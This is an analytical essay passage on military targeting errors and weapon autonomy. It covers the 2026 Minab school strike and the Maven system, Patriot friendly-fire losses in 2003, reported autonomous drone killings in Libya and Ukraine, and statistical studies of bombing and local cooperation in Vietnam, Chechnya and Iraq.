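Many critics blamed AI within days of the school strike in Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign instead blamed the people who compile target lists from intelligence and satellite photographs over decades. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search could have found the school. Reuters had found it in a list of Iranian businesses.

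Palantir also denies responsibility. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software had failed.

The record was wrong long before Maven processed it, and a slower planning staff with paper files could have bombed the same building. But Maven may still have contributed to the bombing. Officials in the Pentagon's inquiry said that some Central Command personnel relied on it too much and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this. If the personnel took the absence of a warning to mean that someone or something had checked the site, they made an error of omission.

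CNN's account is hard to reconcile with that one. Its sources said that warnings about old records did appear and that commanders overrode them. Perhaps the warnings covered a record's age, while staff expected Maven to detect contradictions within the record. Or different people may have made different mistakes. If staff lacked a warning, better software could supply one, but if commanders dismissed the warnings they had, they would probably have dismissed another.

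After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags anything that might disqualify it. An anonymous source familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies, but gave no numbers. This still suggests that a program could have checked more than 1,000 sites in the time available, which the remaining civilian-protection officer could not have done. The program would have needed access to the tool in which the analyst wrote the 2019 note, or to another source that mentioned the school.

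Sources also disagree about the role of Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, which Palantir had built into Maven. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing the school. According to Albergotti, Maven used Claude mainly to scan and summarise documents.

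No published finding shows that software alone decided to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, and none of the reporting contradicts that. People also had many opportunities to find the mistake, starting at least seven years before the war.

They did not know that the building was now a school. No one had to interpret how people dressed or behaved, as the crew over Uruzgan tried to do with the dawn prayer. Knowledge of Iranian customs might have mattered, but only to someone who knew that the building had classrooms, and no official has said that anyone did. The strike came on a Saturday morning, when an American planner might have assumed that classrooms would be empty, but Saturday is an ordinary school day in Iran.

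A current list of schools would therefore have been more useful to Central Command than an anthropologist. It would not have helped the men in Gaza who were using phones that had belonged to someone else, because no public source records who carries which phone. Facts about buildings are easier to store than facts about people and go out of date more slowly.

### The UN mission's findings and the unpublished inquiry

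In September 2026 the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The mission found that the school was a clearly identifiable civilian building with no military use. It also found that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a missile meant for the base having missed.

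The mission also judged that the United States had been reckless, which is more serious than negligence. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission thought the Americans knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and went ahead. The overridden warnings CNN described would partly support this. A commander who approves targets from old records knows that some of the records are probably wrong, but not which ones. Whether that is enough for a war crime depends on how much risk he knowingly accepted across the whole list.

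Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already reached a similar legal view in March, saying that the mistake could not be called blameless because the United States had not taken all feasible precautions. The White House dismissed the UN mission's report, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Cooper had told Congress in May that the school lay on an active cruise missile base, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. Even if the base next door was active, the children would still have been civilians and the school a civilian building unless someone was using it for military purposes. Amnesty nevertheless urged Iran to move civilians away from military sites where possible.

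The mission reported that the Americans had intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and failed to verify it. Bloomberg's sources instead described a fixed site that stayed on the list under an old label. Both accounts could be true, but a report about a commander would mean that someone had recently considered this site, which would make the failure to notice the school harder to excuse.

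The Pentagon's report could settle this. Lawmakers demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, Bloomberg's sources said the report had been nearly complete for several months. The Pentagon still had not released it and said the incident remained under investigation. The public therefore does not know which images the reviewers saw, whether the Minab record itself contained a warning, or why Maven ranked the site as highly as it did. Central Command also has not disclosed whether it used target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip that check on the first day of a new campaign, according to The Decoder.

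## Weapons that select targets without a person's approval

In Gaza and Iran, a person at least nominally approved each strike. For decades, air defence crews have used weapons that can fire without such approval, and official inquiries have examined their mistakes fairly thoroughly. There is much less evidence on autonomous attacks against people on the ground, and most of it comes from governments at war or from companies that supply them.

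### Friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

Patriot, an American air defence system, tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s, described its semi-automatic and automatic modes in a report for the think tank CNAS (2017). In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to order each launch, so a person is "in the loop". In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, so the person is "on the loop".

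In both modes, software classifies each object on the radar. The operators see the classifications as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The system also sends a coded radio challenge, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically.

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq: a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both men on board, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, the software had classified one aircraft as a radar-homing missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

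A crew approved the shot at the Tornado, but a British board of inquiry later found that it had about a minute to decide. The Tornado did not answer the coded challenge, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so a neighbouring unit had to relay its messages. The crew could check little except the screen, and it had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

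According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), nobody ordered the shot that killed the F/A-18's pilot. Officers saw what looked like a ballistic missile and told a battery to make its launchers ready. The battery fired because it was in automatic mode. The false classification mattered more than the mode, since nobody had a good way to check it whichever mode the battery was in.

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition missions, or roughly one in 20,500. Because only nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas it was defending, those two aircraft made up 18% of its 11 engagements, a share that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported and called unacceptable. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, a large share of the alarms from even very accurate software will be false.

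The Defense Science Board still judged the missile defence a substantial success, because none of the nine missiles did any damage. It found that the friend-or-foe equipment had performed very poorly, as it had in training exercises, and that Patriot and other air defence systems shared too little data. The largely automatic procedure would suit a heavy missile attack, but it was poorly suited to skies with many friendly aircraft. The Board recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

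Training would matter a good deal, because giving an officer a veto does not give them the skills to use it. For 12 years the Army had trained Patriot officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

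### Why Libya does not prove an autonomous killing

Many news reports in 2021 suggested that an autonomous weapon had hunted people for the first time, in Libya in 2020. They relied on one paragraph of a long report, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). That paragraph describes attacks on supply convoys and on retreating fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar.

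The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the Panel's wording, which is ambiguous. The Panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other munitions had "remotely engaged" these forces. The "or" means that any particular attack may not have involved the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, and "remotely" could mean that a pilot carried it out. The Panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, which describes how they were set up but not what happened in any one strike.

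The Kargu-2 can also fly under manual control (KPBS, 2021), so finding one at the scene would not establish which mode it had been in. The Panel also does not say for certain that such a weapon killed anyone (Lieber Institute, *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone*, 2021). The manufacturer, STM, has denied that the drone can strike autonomously (Shephard Media, *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*), although the company had advertised the drone's machine learning and image processing. An autonomous attack in Libya is plausible, but proving one would require evidence that a particular drone was choosing its own target when it struck.

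### Jamming and the last seconds of flight

In Ukraine, autonomy has spread largely because drones lose contact with their pilots. A small attack drone sends video to its pilot by radio, and the pilot sends steering commands back. Russian jammers drown out these signals, and hills or buildings can block them as the drone descends. The pilot may lose the video in the last seconds, when steering matters most.

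Many Ukrainian drones now have a "target lock" to counter Russian jamming of the operator's link, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* (August 2026), which relays a Business Insider report. A person finds and chooses the target, then marks it for the drone's camera and guidance software. The software keeps the target in view, corrects the course, and finishes the attack if the link breaks. The Hornet, a medium-range drone that communicates by satellite, needs the lock even without jamming, because a steep dive can turn its antenna away from the satellite.

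The United States classes such a drone as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. But once the drone loses its link, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian walks up to the vehicle.

Drones can withstand jamming without autonomy. Both sides in the Russia-Ukraine war fly some that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer cannot affect, so the pilot keeps control until impact. But the cable limits the drone's range, and every drone still needs a pilot. Ukraine has the smaller army and hopes that autonomy will let one person manage many drones. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that such incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

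Sources disagree about how far this has already happened. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that all systems now at the front keep a person in the loop to a large extent. Ukrainian soldiers in Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) also said that people make the decision to attack. But an expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says AI selects and recognises targets in practically every long-range strike on Russian supplies that Ukraine's drone forces publicise. These sources may mean different things by "selecting", since a drone that a person has sent after a particular fuel truck still has to find the truck in the camera image.

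Headlines add to the confusion about which weapons select their own targets. Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* describes a system that automates 95% of an interception, but an operator still picks the target and orders the strike. The Shahed is a long-range attack drone with nobody on board, so automating its interception raises few of the questions that automating an attack on people does.

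Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, also said in April 2026 that computer vision finds hidden equipment and soldiers that people struggle to spot, according to Channel 24's *Федоров раскрыл, как ИИ уже воюет на фронте*. The system highlights what it finds for drone pilots and artillery crews, so in this use it supports decisions that people make. Nobody can judge how well it works without knowing how many hidden objects it misses and how often it gives false alarms.

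### Two reports of killing by autonomous drones

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi described what may have been the first autonomous killing of soldiers in combat. He had supplied the technology for ten quadcopters that flew three to five kilometres to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and then switched to a "Terminator mode". In this mode they had no link to anyone, and their software attacked whatever it found in a set area. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

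The evidence is weaker than the quotation suggests. According to TSN's *Как украинские дроны с ШИ впервые в истории сами решили убить оккупантов*, which relays a New Scientist report, the drones sent back no video. The unit later flew a piloted drone over the area, saw several dead soldiers and a wrecked truck, and concluded that the quadcopters had hit them. Artillery and ordinary drones were also killing soldiers on that front, so these losses may have had another cause. Kokhanovskyi was not present, and the defence ministry did not answer questions about the test.

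Even the date of the test is uncertain. Kokhanovskyi said it took place two years earlier, which would be mid-2024, but he also said it was part of a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the killings as unconfirmed. Kokhanovskyi also said that Ukraine never adopted the method more widely. Companies at the same press conference said the government forbids AI in the final stage of an attack. They probably meant that AI may not choose the target, because a literal ban would also rule out the target lock.

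There is better physical evidence for a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya, a cheap mass-produced drone, killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and other outlets relay a New York Times investigation, for which Ukrainian officers and forensic experts described the wreckage.

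Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the experts' reasons for thinking the drone was autonomous. It had a camera but no antenna for contact with an operator, and the group of about six drones it flew in gave off no radio signals. It carried a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer's memory was not encrypted, so the experts could read terrain images for navigation and code that they said listed the kinds of object to attack. They believe people programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and choose a target there by itself, such as a propane tank.

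The code is the strongest evidence that the drone selected its own target, because it would have had little purpose on a drone that was only flying to set coordinates. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna alone would not prove this, because the drone could have been following a fixed route. The computer alone would not prove it either, since a drone can use one just to navigate. But the experts work for one side in the war, and the wreckage that reporters photographed came from two other drones. According to Rzeczpospolita, Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, said the deaths would be the first documented case of their kind if the findings hold up.

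An AI-guided Russian drone killed three civilians in Ukraine when it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The civilians were apparently not its target, so the software did not mistake them for fighters. People had already chosen to attack a petrol station in an inhabited city, and a human pilot with the same target might have killed the same three people.

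Fedorov, who was no longer minister by then, said Ukraine had tested its own fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. As of late August, there were no known deaths from those tests.

Outside Ukraine, many claims of autonomy are based on little more than the presence of a drone. Both sides in Sudan's war have attacked with drones, but a drone's model alone does not establish whether a person chose the target. The basic version of Iran's Shahed flies to coordinates that people enter before launch. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, searches for its own targets, but it homes in on enemy radar signals. There seems to be no public evidence from Sudan or the Middle East in 2025 or 2026 that shows which mode a weapon was in when it killed somebody.

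### A tank on an empty front and a fighter in a town

Software needs almost no cultural understanding to recognise tanks on a front that residents have fled, because civilians do not own tanks. It may still attack a wreck or a decoy, but the main result is a wasted drone.

As with the men on the dirt road, recognising a rifle is not enough in an inhabited town. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that a drone's AI compares camera images with stored examples and does not "understand" a situation as an operator does.

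A propane tank is easy to recognise in any country, but recognising one does not establish who is sheltering beside it. Residents' defences can also mislead software. Zaporizhzhia has put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting and propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, so a hidden object there may well be civilian.

A weapon's success on a front empty of civilians is weak evidence of how it would perform in towns, because it can succeed on such a front without distinguishing fighters from civilians. The invented figures below compare a weapon that attacks every person it detects with one that correctly classifies 90% of fighters and 90% of civilians. Each weapon detects 1,000 people in each place.

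| | Evacuated front | Inhabited town |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fighters among the 1,000 people | 990 | 50 |
| Civilians among the 1,000 people | 10 | 950 |
| Share of people attacked who are fighters, if the weapon attacks everyone | 99% | 5% |
| Share of people attacked who are fighters, if it classifies 90% correctly | 99.9% | 32% |

The two weapons would produce almost identical results on the front but very different results in the town, where even the better weapon would attack about two civilians for every fighter. A force that had used either weapon only on the front could honestly report excellent results without knowing what would happen in the town. "Terminator mode", as Kokhanovskyi described it, was a weapon of the first kind.

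Fronts are seldom completely empty of civilians. Several hundred people were still living in Chasiv Yar in the spring of 2024, according to local officials. Soldiers may also be wounded or trying to surrender, and a drone that attacks everyone it finds would kill them too.

Drones with human pilots can also endanger civilians in a town. In 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had deliberately hunted civilians in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson. The operators could see whom they were attacking, and being better able to recognize civilians would not have stopped them.

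### Why the records are so poor

An attack drone usually destroys its own memory when it explodes, and one without a communications link sends back no video. Investigators therefore learn most from drones that fail to explode, like the two whose wreckage reporters photographed in Ukraine. Drones that failed may not be typical of those that worked.

No public record from Ukraine gives an independently checked error rate for weapons that choose their own targets. Calculating one would require knowing what each drone attacked and what it should have left alone, across many more attacks than in the "Terminator" test. Even if all ten quadcopters in that test had attacked only soldiers, the result would hardly rule out an error rate of one in four, because a weapon that makes a mistake in 26% of its attacks has about a 5% chance of getting ten right in a row (0.74¹⁰).

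United Nations monitors count the civilians killed by drones in Ukraine, but the physical evidence from a strike seldom shows whether a pilot or a program chose the target. A useful log would record which mode was active, how the software classified the target, and when the drone lost its link to the pilot. Ukraine could also publish the code from the Zaporizhzhia drones. Outsiders could then check what the software was built to detect, but Russia would learn how much the investigators had found out.

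## Statistical studies of air power, ground presence and local cooperation

There are too few records of autonomous attacks to show how such weapons affect a war fought among civilians. Earlier wars provide far more data on whether an armed force that keeps its distance from local people gets less information and help from them. The forces in those wars rode in armoured vehicles, bombed villages from the air or flew drones by satellite link. Because humans authorised the attacks in all of these wars, the data are evidence about the effects of distance and firepower, but not of autonomous weapons.

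Most researchers in this field count insurgent attacks, which is an imperfect measure of local support. Attacks may fall because villagers are informing on the insurgents, but also because the villagers are terrified, the insurgents have moved elsewhere, or the insurgents control the area so firmly that they have nobody left to attack.

### Soldiers in vehicles

For *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), the political scientist Jason Lyall and the US Army officer Isaiah Wilson collected data on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Governments won about two in five of the wars after the First World War, down from about four in five of the earlier ones.

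Lyall and Wilson mainly blame mechanisation. A nineteenth-century army walked and bought or seized much of its food along the way, so its soldiers dealt with villagers constantly. A modern army lives on large bases, brings in its fuel and food, and drives through villages without stopping, so its soldiers learn less about who the insurgents are. They then reward and punish the wrong people, which can produce more insurgents.

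To test this, Lyall and Wilson compared armies with different numbers of soldiers per vehicle. The more mechanised armies were more likely to lose, as were foreign occupiers and armies whose enemies had outside support. The main difficulty is that armies acquired vehicles while much else was changing, and a statistical model can adjust only for changes that somebody has measured. Over the same period, nationalism spread, empires became less popular at home, and insurgents got radios and cheap automatic rifles.

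To hold the army and the period constant, Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division, with its tanks and armoured vehicles, occupied the area around Tikrit. The 101st Airborne Division had far fewer armoured vehicles and patrolled much of the Mosul area on foot. Lyall and Wilson write that the 101st learned more about local people and used force more selectively.

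But two divisions are a very small sample, and their areas were different. Tikrit was Saddam Hussein's home region, where many people had lost their jobs and status when he fell. The 101st also had a commander, David Petraeus, who made reconstruction a priority, and Wilson had been one of the division's planners. In early 2004 the 101st was replaced in Mosul by a force less than half its size that used wheeled armoured vehicles, and that November insurgents overran much of the city. This is consistent with the argument about vehicles, but equally consistent with the simpler explanation that Mosul needed more soldiers.

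A drone crew in Nevada is further from villagers than any soldier in an armoured vehicle. But a drone, unlike the vehicle, collects information itself, so the effect of replacing patrols with drones depends on whether video can supply what villagers would have told the patrol. Video could have shown the patrol which way the Uruzgan convoy was driving, but not who was in it.

### Chechen and Russian sweeps

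Soldiers who do meet villagers may still learn little if they are outsiders. During the second Chechen war, Russian troops and Chechens who had sided with Moscow carried out sweeps (*zachistki*), in which they surrounded a village, searched the houses and took men away. *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?* (Lyall 2010) compares villages that pro-Russian Chechens swept between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that only Russians swept. Insurgent attacks fell by about 40% after the Chechen sweeps relative to the Russian ones.

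Commanders did not assign the units at random. They may have sent Chechens to villages where they expected success, or relied on them more as the insurgency weakened. Lyall matched villages to reduce this problem, but a commander might have known that a village was tired of the war even if no one had recorded it.

If the Chechen units did cause the difference, knowledge is only one possible reason. Good Authority's *Ethnic Identity and Insurgent Violence* reports that Chechen soldiers identified insurgents more accurately and could threaten them and their families more credibly. A Chechen soldier might know whose cousin had joined the rebels, and the family would be aware of this. Lyall also raised the possibility that some of these soldiers may have been insurgents themselves, and so would recognise former comrades and know where they hid, unlike a Chechen who had grown up in Moscow. Lyall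 thought that neither ethnic solidarity nor a difference in tactics explained the drop well, but he called his evidence for the other mechanisms tentative.

A distant force could use only some of these advantages, so it matters which mechanism was at work. A man who knows the village can tell a drone crew over the radio which house belongs to whom. But he cannot give the crew his ability to make credible threats, which depends on his staying in the district, or having friends there, to carry them out. Threatening a suspect's relatives is also illegal, and it can produce cooperation without consent, so the fall in attacks is not evidence that Chechen villagers regarded these units as legitimate.

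### How a computer graded Vietnamese hamlets

Vietnam provides a better test of bombing. The United States dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every inhabitant of South Vietnam. A simple comparison of bombed and unbombed places would be misleading, because planners were more likely to bomb places where the insurgency was already growing. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) avoids this problem by using a quirk in the American computer program that graded each hamlet's security, which created something close to an experiment.

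The program belonged to the Hamlet Evaluation System. American district advisers had originally graded hamlets from A (very secure) to E (very insecure) based on their own impressions. After two studies in 1968 showed that the grades did not always match conditions, a defence contractor designed a more objective method. From July 1969 the advisers and their Vietnamese counterparts answered 169 questions about security, politics and the economy in each hamlet, some monthly and some quarterly. The answers were then entered into mainframe computers.

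The program sorted most of the questions into 19 groups and scored each group separately with Bayes' rule, the formula used earlier to work out what a carried rifle shows. It started with an equal probability that a hamlet belonged to each of the five classes. It then revised these probabilities using a table of how often each answer to a question would occur in hamlets of each class. Classes were worth from five points for an A to one point for an E, and the program averaged these points, weighted by the probabilities, to get a score between 1 and 5.

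The table shows a worked example that uses an invented group of two questions. The advisers report that nobody saw guerrillas in the hamlet that month and that the hamlet chief sleeps there at night.

| Class | Points | Chance of "no guerrillas seen" in this class | Chance of "chief sleeps here" in this class | Probability that the hamlet belongs to this class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 95% | 90% | 60.3% |
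| B | 4 | 70% | 60% | 29.6% |
| C | 3 | 40% | 30% | 8.5% |
| D | 2 | 20% | 10% | 1.4% |
| E | 1 | 5% | 5% | 0.2% |

To get the last column, the program multiplies the two chances in each row and divides each product by the sum of all five. Weighting the points by these probabilities gives a score of 4.49. The program rounds this to the nearest whole number, so the hamlet would get a 4, or B, whereas a score of 4.51 would have given it an A.

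The figures in such tables were partly guesswork. The system's designers surveyed some officers on how likely each answer was in each class of hamlet. The officers disagreed widely, so the designers discarded the most extreme replies and averaged the rest. In the invented example, if the average for chiefs sleeping in B hamlets had been 50% instead of 60%, the score would have been 4.51 and the hamlet would have been rated A, even though nothing in it had changed.

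Finally, the program merged the 19 rounded scores two or three at a time until one grade remained, the only one military planners saw. When it merged two scores, it took the average and rounded down, so a 5 and a 4 made a 4. One group's score could therefore lower the whole hamlet's grade by falling just short of a threshold.

They used it, among other information, to plan the following weeks' air strikes. Most strikes were planned in advance, and more than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not responses to current intelligence. The program would now be called a decision-support system. Its thresholds, like the Israeli army's cut-off score for Lavender, separated almost identical cases.

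Dell and Querubin reconstructed the unrounded scores, which the computers never saved. They found the probability tables in uncatalogued papers at an army base in Washington. The advisers' answers survived on tapes that lawyers had subpoenaed in a case involving IBM. The reconstructed scores let them compare hamlets that narrowly missed a higher grade with hamlets that narrowly achieved one.

In the quarter after the grading, the share of months with air or artillery fire was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for hamlets just above one. The average share was 28%. Several checks suggest that the grade caused the difference. The two groups had similar levels of bombing before the grading. In a 1969 trial, the computer calculated grades that nobody circulated, and these grades had no effect on later bombing. Armed forces also did not immediately send more ground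 troops or militia to the hamlets with lower grades, or carry out more naval attacks there, so bombing was the main difference between the groups.

### What followed the bombing

The next table gives Dell and Querubin's estimates of how an average amount of bombing, compared with none, affected a hamlet up to the American withdrawal. "Viet Cong" was the American name for the communist insurgents in the south.

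| Outcome | Average | Estimated effect of bombing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A guerrilla squad of local villagers is active | 38% | +27 points |
| The Viet Cong's political organisation is active | 25% | +25 points |
| Armed Viet Cong are present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 points |
| The Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 points |
| The village government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 points |
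| Children have access to a primary school | 88% | −16 points |
| Households take part in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 points |

The guerrilla squads are the most revealing outcome because their members came from the village itself, so more squads meant new recruits, not just insurgents arriving from elsewhere. The decline in tax collection and schooling is evidence about the government's standing as well as the insurgents' strength. American strategists had hoped that bombing would scare villagers into supporting the government or drive them into the cities. Dell and Querubin found no such mass migration and little sign that people in neighbouring hamlets learned to avoid the Viet Cong.

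Errors in the grades also compounded. Bombing damaged security in a hamlet, which lowered its next grade and made further bombing more likely. Security in a hamlet that got a B instead of an A because of a rounding error could therefore worsen until the hamlet deserved the B.

The direction of these estimates is more reliable than their size. Being just below a threshold increased bombing over the rest of the war by only 4.4 percentage points. Average bombing was 26%, so Dell and Querubin scaled up the observed differences about sixfold to estimate its effect. Their 27-point estimate for guerrilla squads comes from an observed difference of roughly 4.5 points. Scaling increases the margin of error in the same proportion, and the usual 95% range for this estimate runs from about 5 to 49 points. The range for attacks just includes zero. Taken literally, the table would also mean that the Viet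 Cong's political organisation hardly existed in hamlets without bombing, since its average presence and the estimated effect of bombing on it are both 25 points. The method measures the effect on hamlets whose bombing depended on the grade, and the effect on others may have been smaller.

The advisers who answered the questions might also have reported more insurgents in bombed hamlets to justify the bombing, so Dell and Querubin checked their results against separate military records and surveys by Vietnamese interviewers. Over the course of the war, American troops launched more attacks near the more heavily bombed hamlets, as one would expect if insurgents were active there. In the surveys, people in hamlets below the thresholds reported more Viet Cong terrorism and rated local officials and police as less effective.

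Planners also knew least about the hamlets that were bombed because of their grade. When they had detailed intelligence on an important target, they would have bombed it whatever its grade, so such strikes did not influence the estimates. The bombing was also inaccurate, with only half the bombs from one common type of aircraft landing within 447 feet of the target. A modern missile would be far more accurate, but accuracy was not the problem in Kabul, where the missile hit the car that the strike cell had chosen. The Vietnamese evidence is most relevant to a force that attacks many places with little information about them, and faster targeting makes this more likely unless intelligence gathering speeds up too.

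One careful study, *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall, 2009), found contrary evidence by examining Russian artillery fire on Chechen villages. Lyall argued that the shelling was close to random because soldiers, many of them drunk, fired at random intervals. Shelled villages afterwards had about 24% fewer insurgent attacks than similar unshelled villages.

A difference in timing cannot explain the contradiction. Lyall looked only at the months after the shelling, but in Vietnam security was already worse in the quarter after the grading. Insurgents in Chechnya may have been more dependent on villagers who begged them to stay away, or too few to replace their losses. The Russians may also have left fewer targets behind. Whatever the reason, indiscriminate fire does not always increase insurgent violence. Fewer attacks would not show that the villagers had forgiven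 the Russians, though, and Lyall had no data like those from Vietnam on taxes, schools and civic groups.

### Marines in the villages

In Vietnam, the US Army favoured large search-and-destroy operations with heavy firepower. The Marine Corps instead put small teams into villages alongside the local militia, an arrangement called Combined Action, and tried to win support with schools, clinics and roads. The teams avoided heavy weapons, which could have killed the people they were living with. A team might also learn things from villagers that could not be seen from the air, such as who was away from home at night.

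The Marines commanded the northernmost of South Vietnam's four military regions, and the Army commanded the one to its south. The boundary between them followed old provincial borders. Dell and Querubin compared 302 hamlets within 25 kilometres of this boundary, assuming that hamlets on either side were otherwise alike. They used data from before April 1971, when the Marines withdrew.

Armed Viet Cong were 56 percentage points less likely to be present on the Marine side of the boundary, and attacks on hamlets were 48 points less likely. Schooling and health care were better there. Surveys found that people in the Marines' region were 16 points more likely to say they liked Americans, and that they had more confidence in their own government. Only 13 of the surveyed hamlets lay close to the boundary, so this comparison had to include places up to 100 kilometres away, where more than the commanding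 service may have differed.

The differences in security are surprisingly large, given that armed Viet Cong were present only about a third of the time in the Marines' and Army's hamlets combined. Other measures changed much less. A combined index of security improved by only 10 points, which was not statistically significant, and the Viet Cong's political organisation was as active in the Marines' hamlets as in the Army's. The Marines may therefore have kept fighters away, but they did not clearly reduce the insurgents' influence on local politics.

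Dell and Querubin considered whether the Marines were simply better soldiers. Recruits to both services scored similarly on the armed forces' aptitude test and, from 1967, had equally short basic training. But Marine officers could spend their whole year in combat posts, while Army officers usually spent six months in them. The two sides also differed before the war, when the Marine side had more roads and somewhat more colonial military posts.

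A more serious objection is that the boundary did not fully separate Marines from Army soldiers. In 1967 an Army force that soon became the Americal Division took over much of Quang Ngai, the coastal province on the Marine side, and in 1968 its soldiers carried out the My Lai massacre there. The division served under Marine command, but when advisers began answering the 169 questions in 1969, Army soldiers were operating around many of the hamlets that the comparison counts as the Marines'. The differences might reflect what the Marines had done earlier, the teams that still lived in some villages, or other features of the province.

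The historian Austin Long found further evidence that the services behaved differently in the same places. As Dell and Querubin recount, he studied districts where the Army replaced Marines in 1967. The Army fired much more ammunition than the Marines had, even on days without enemy contact, and it fired 88% of its artillery rounds without a particular target into areas where the enemy might be. People fled their homes at five times the rate they had under the Marines.

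The comparison cannot separate the effects of living in the village, building schools and firing fewer shells, because the Marines did all three. This is a serious gap for a force deciding between remote weapons and patrols, since a distant force could also fire fewer shells, but someone would have to be in the village if the teams succeeded because of what villagers told them. The results also do not show that the Marines' approach was better than staying out of the war, a question that Dell and Querubin expressly left open.

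### Civilian deaths in Iraq

Villagers who don't join the insurgents can still hurt a force by not telling it where the insurgents are. Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro looked for this effect in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), which combined press-based counts of civilian deaths in Iraq with the American military's records of insurgent attacks from 2004 to 2009. They compared week-to-week changes within the same district, reasoning that, at a given level of fighting, whether a bystander dies in a particular week is largely luck.

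Condra and Shapiro found that insurgent attacks in Iraq increased after coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents did. They concluded that Iraqis punished whichever side had killed their neighbours, mainly by giving information to the coalition or withholding it. For example, a resident who knows who planted a roadside bomb can report them and prevent the next one, or stay silent.

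The reactions depended on local politics. Killings by insurgents did not reduce attacks in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular, and killings by the coalition did not increase attacks in mixed-sect districts. A force therefore cannot assume that an accidental death will provoke the same reaction everywhere.

The main objection is that fighting tends to come in waves. The coalition may kill more civilians when a battle is growing, and the growth alone would produce more attacks the following week, even if residents did not change their behaviour. Condra and Shapiro adjusted for earlier trends, but they could not observe the phone calls. Press reports also miss deaths, especially where reporters cannot go.

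The reaction in Iraq may not have lasted. In a 2010 study that Dell and Querubin cite, Condra, Shapiro and other colleagues found that civilian deaths caused by government and coalition forces were followed by more insurgent violence over the next six weeks to six months in Afghanistan, but not in Iraq. Iraqis may have reacted by refusing to inform on insurgents, which can end within weeks, and Afghans by joining the insurgents to avenge relatives, which can lead to years of fighting.

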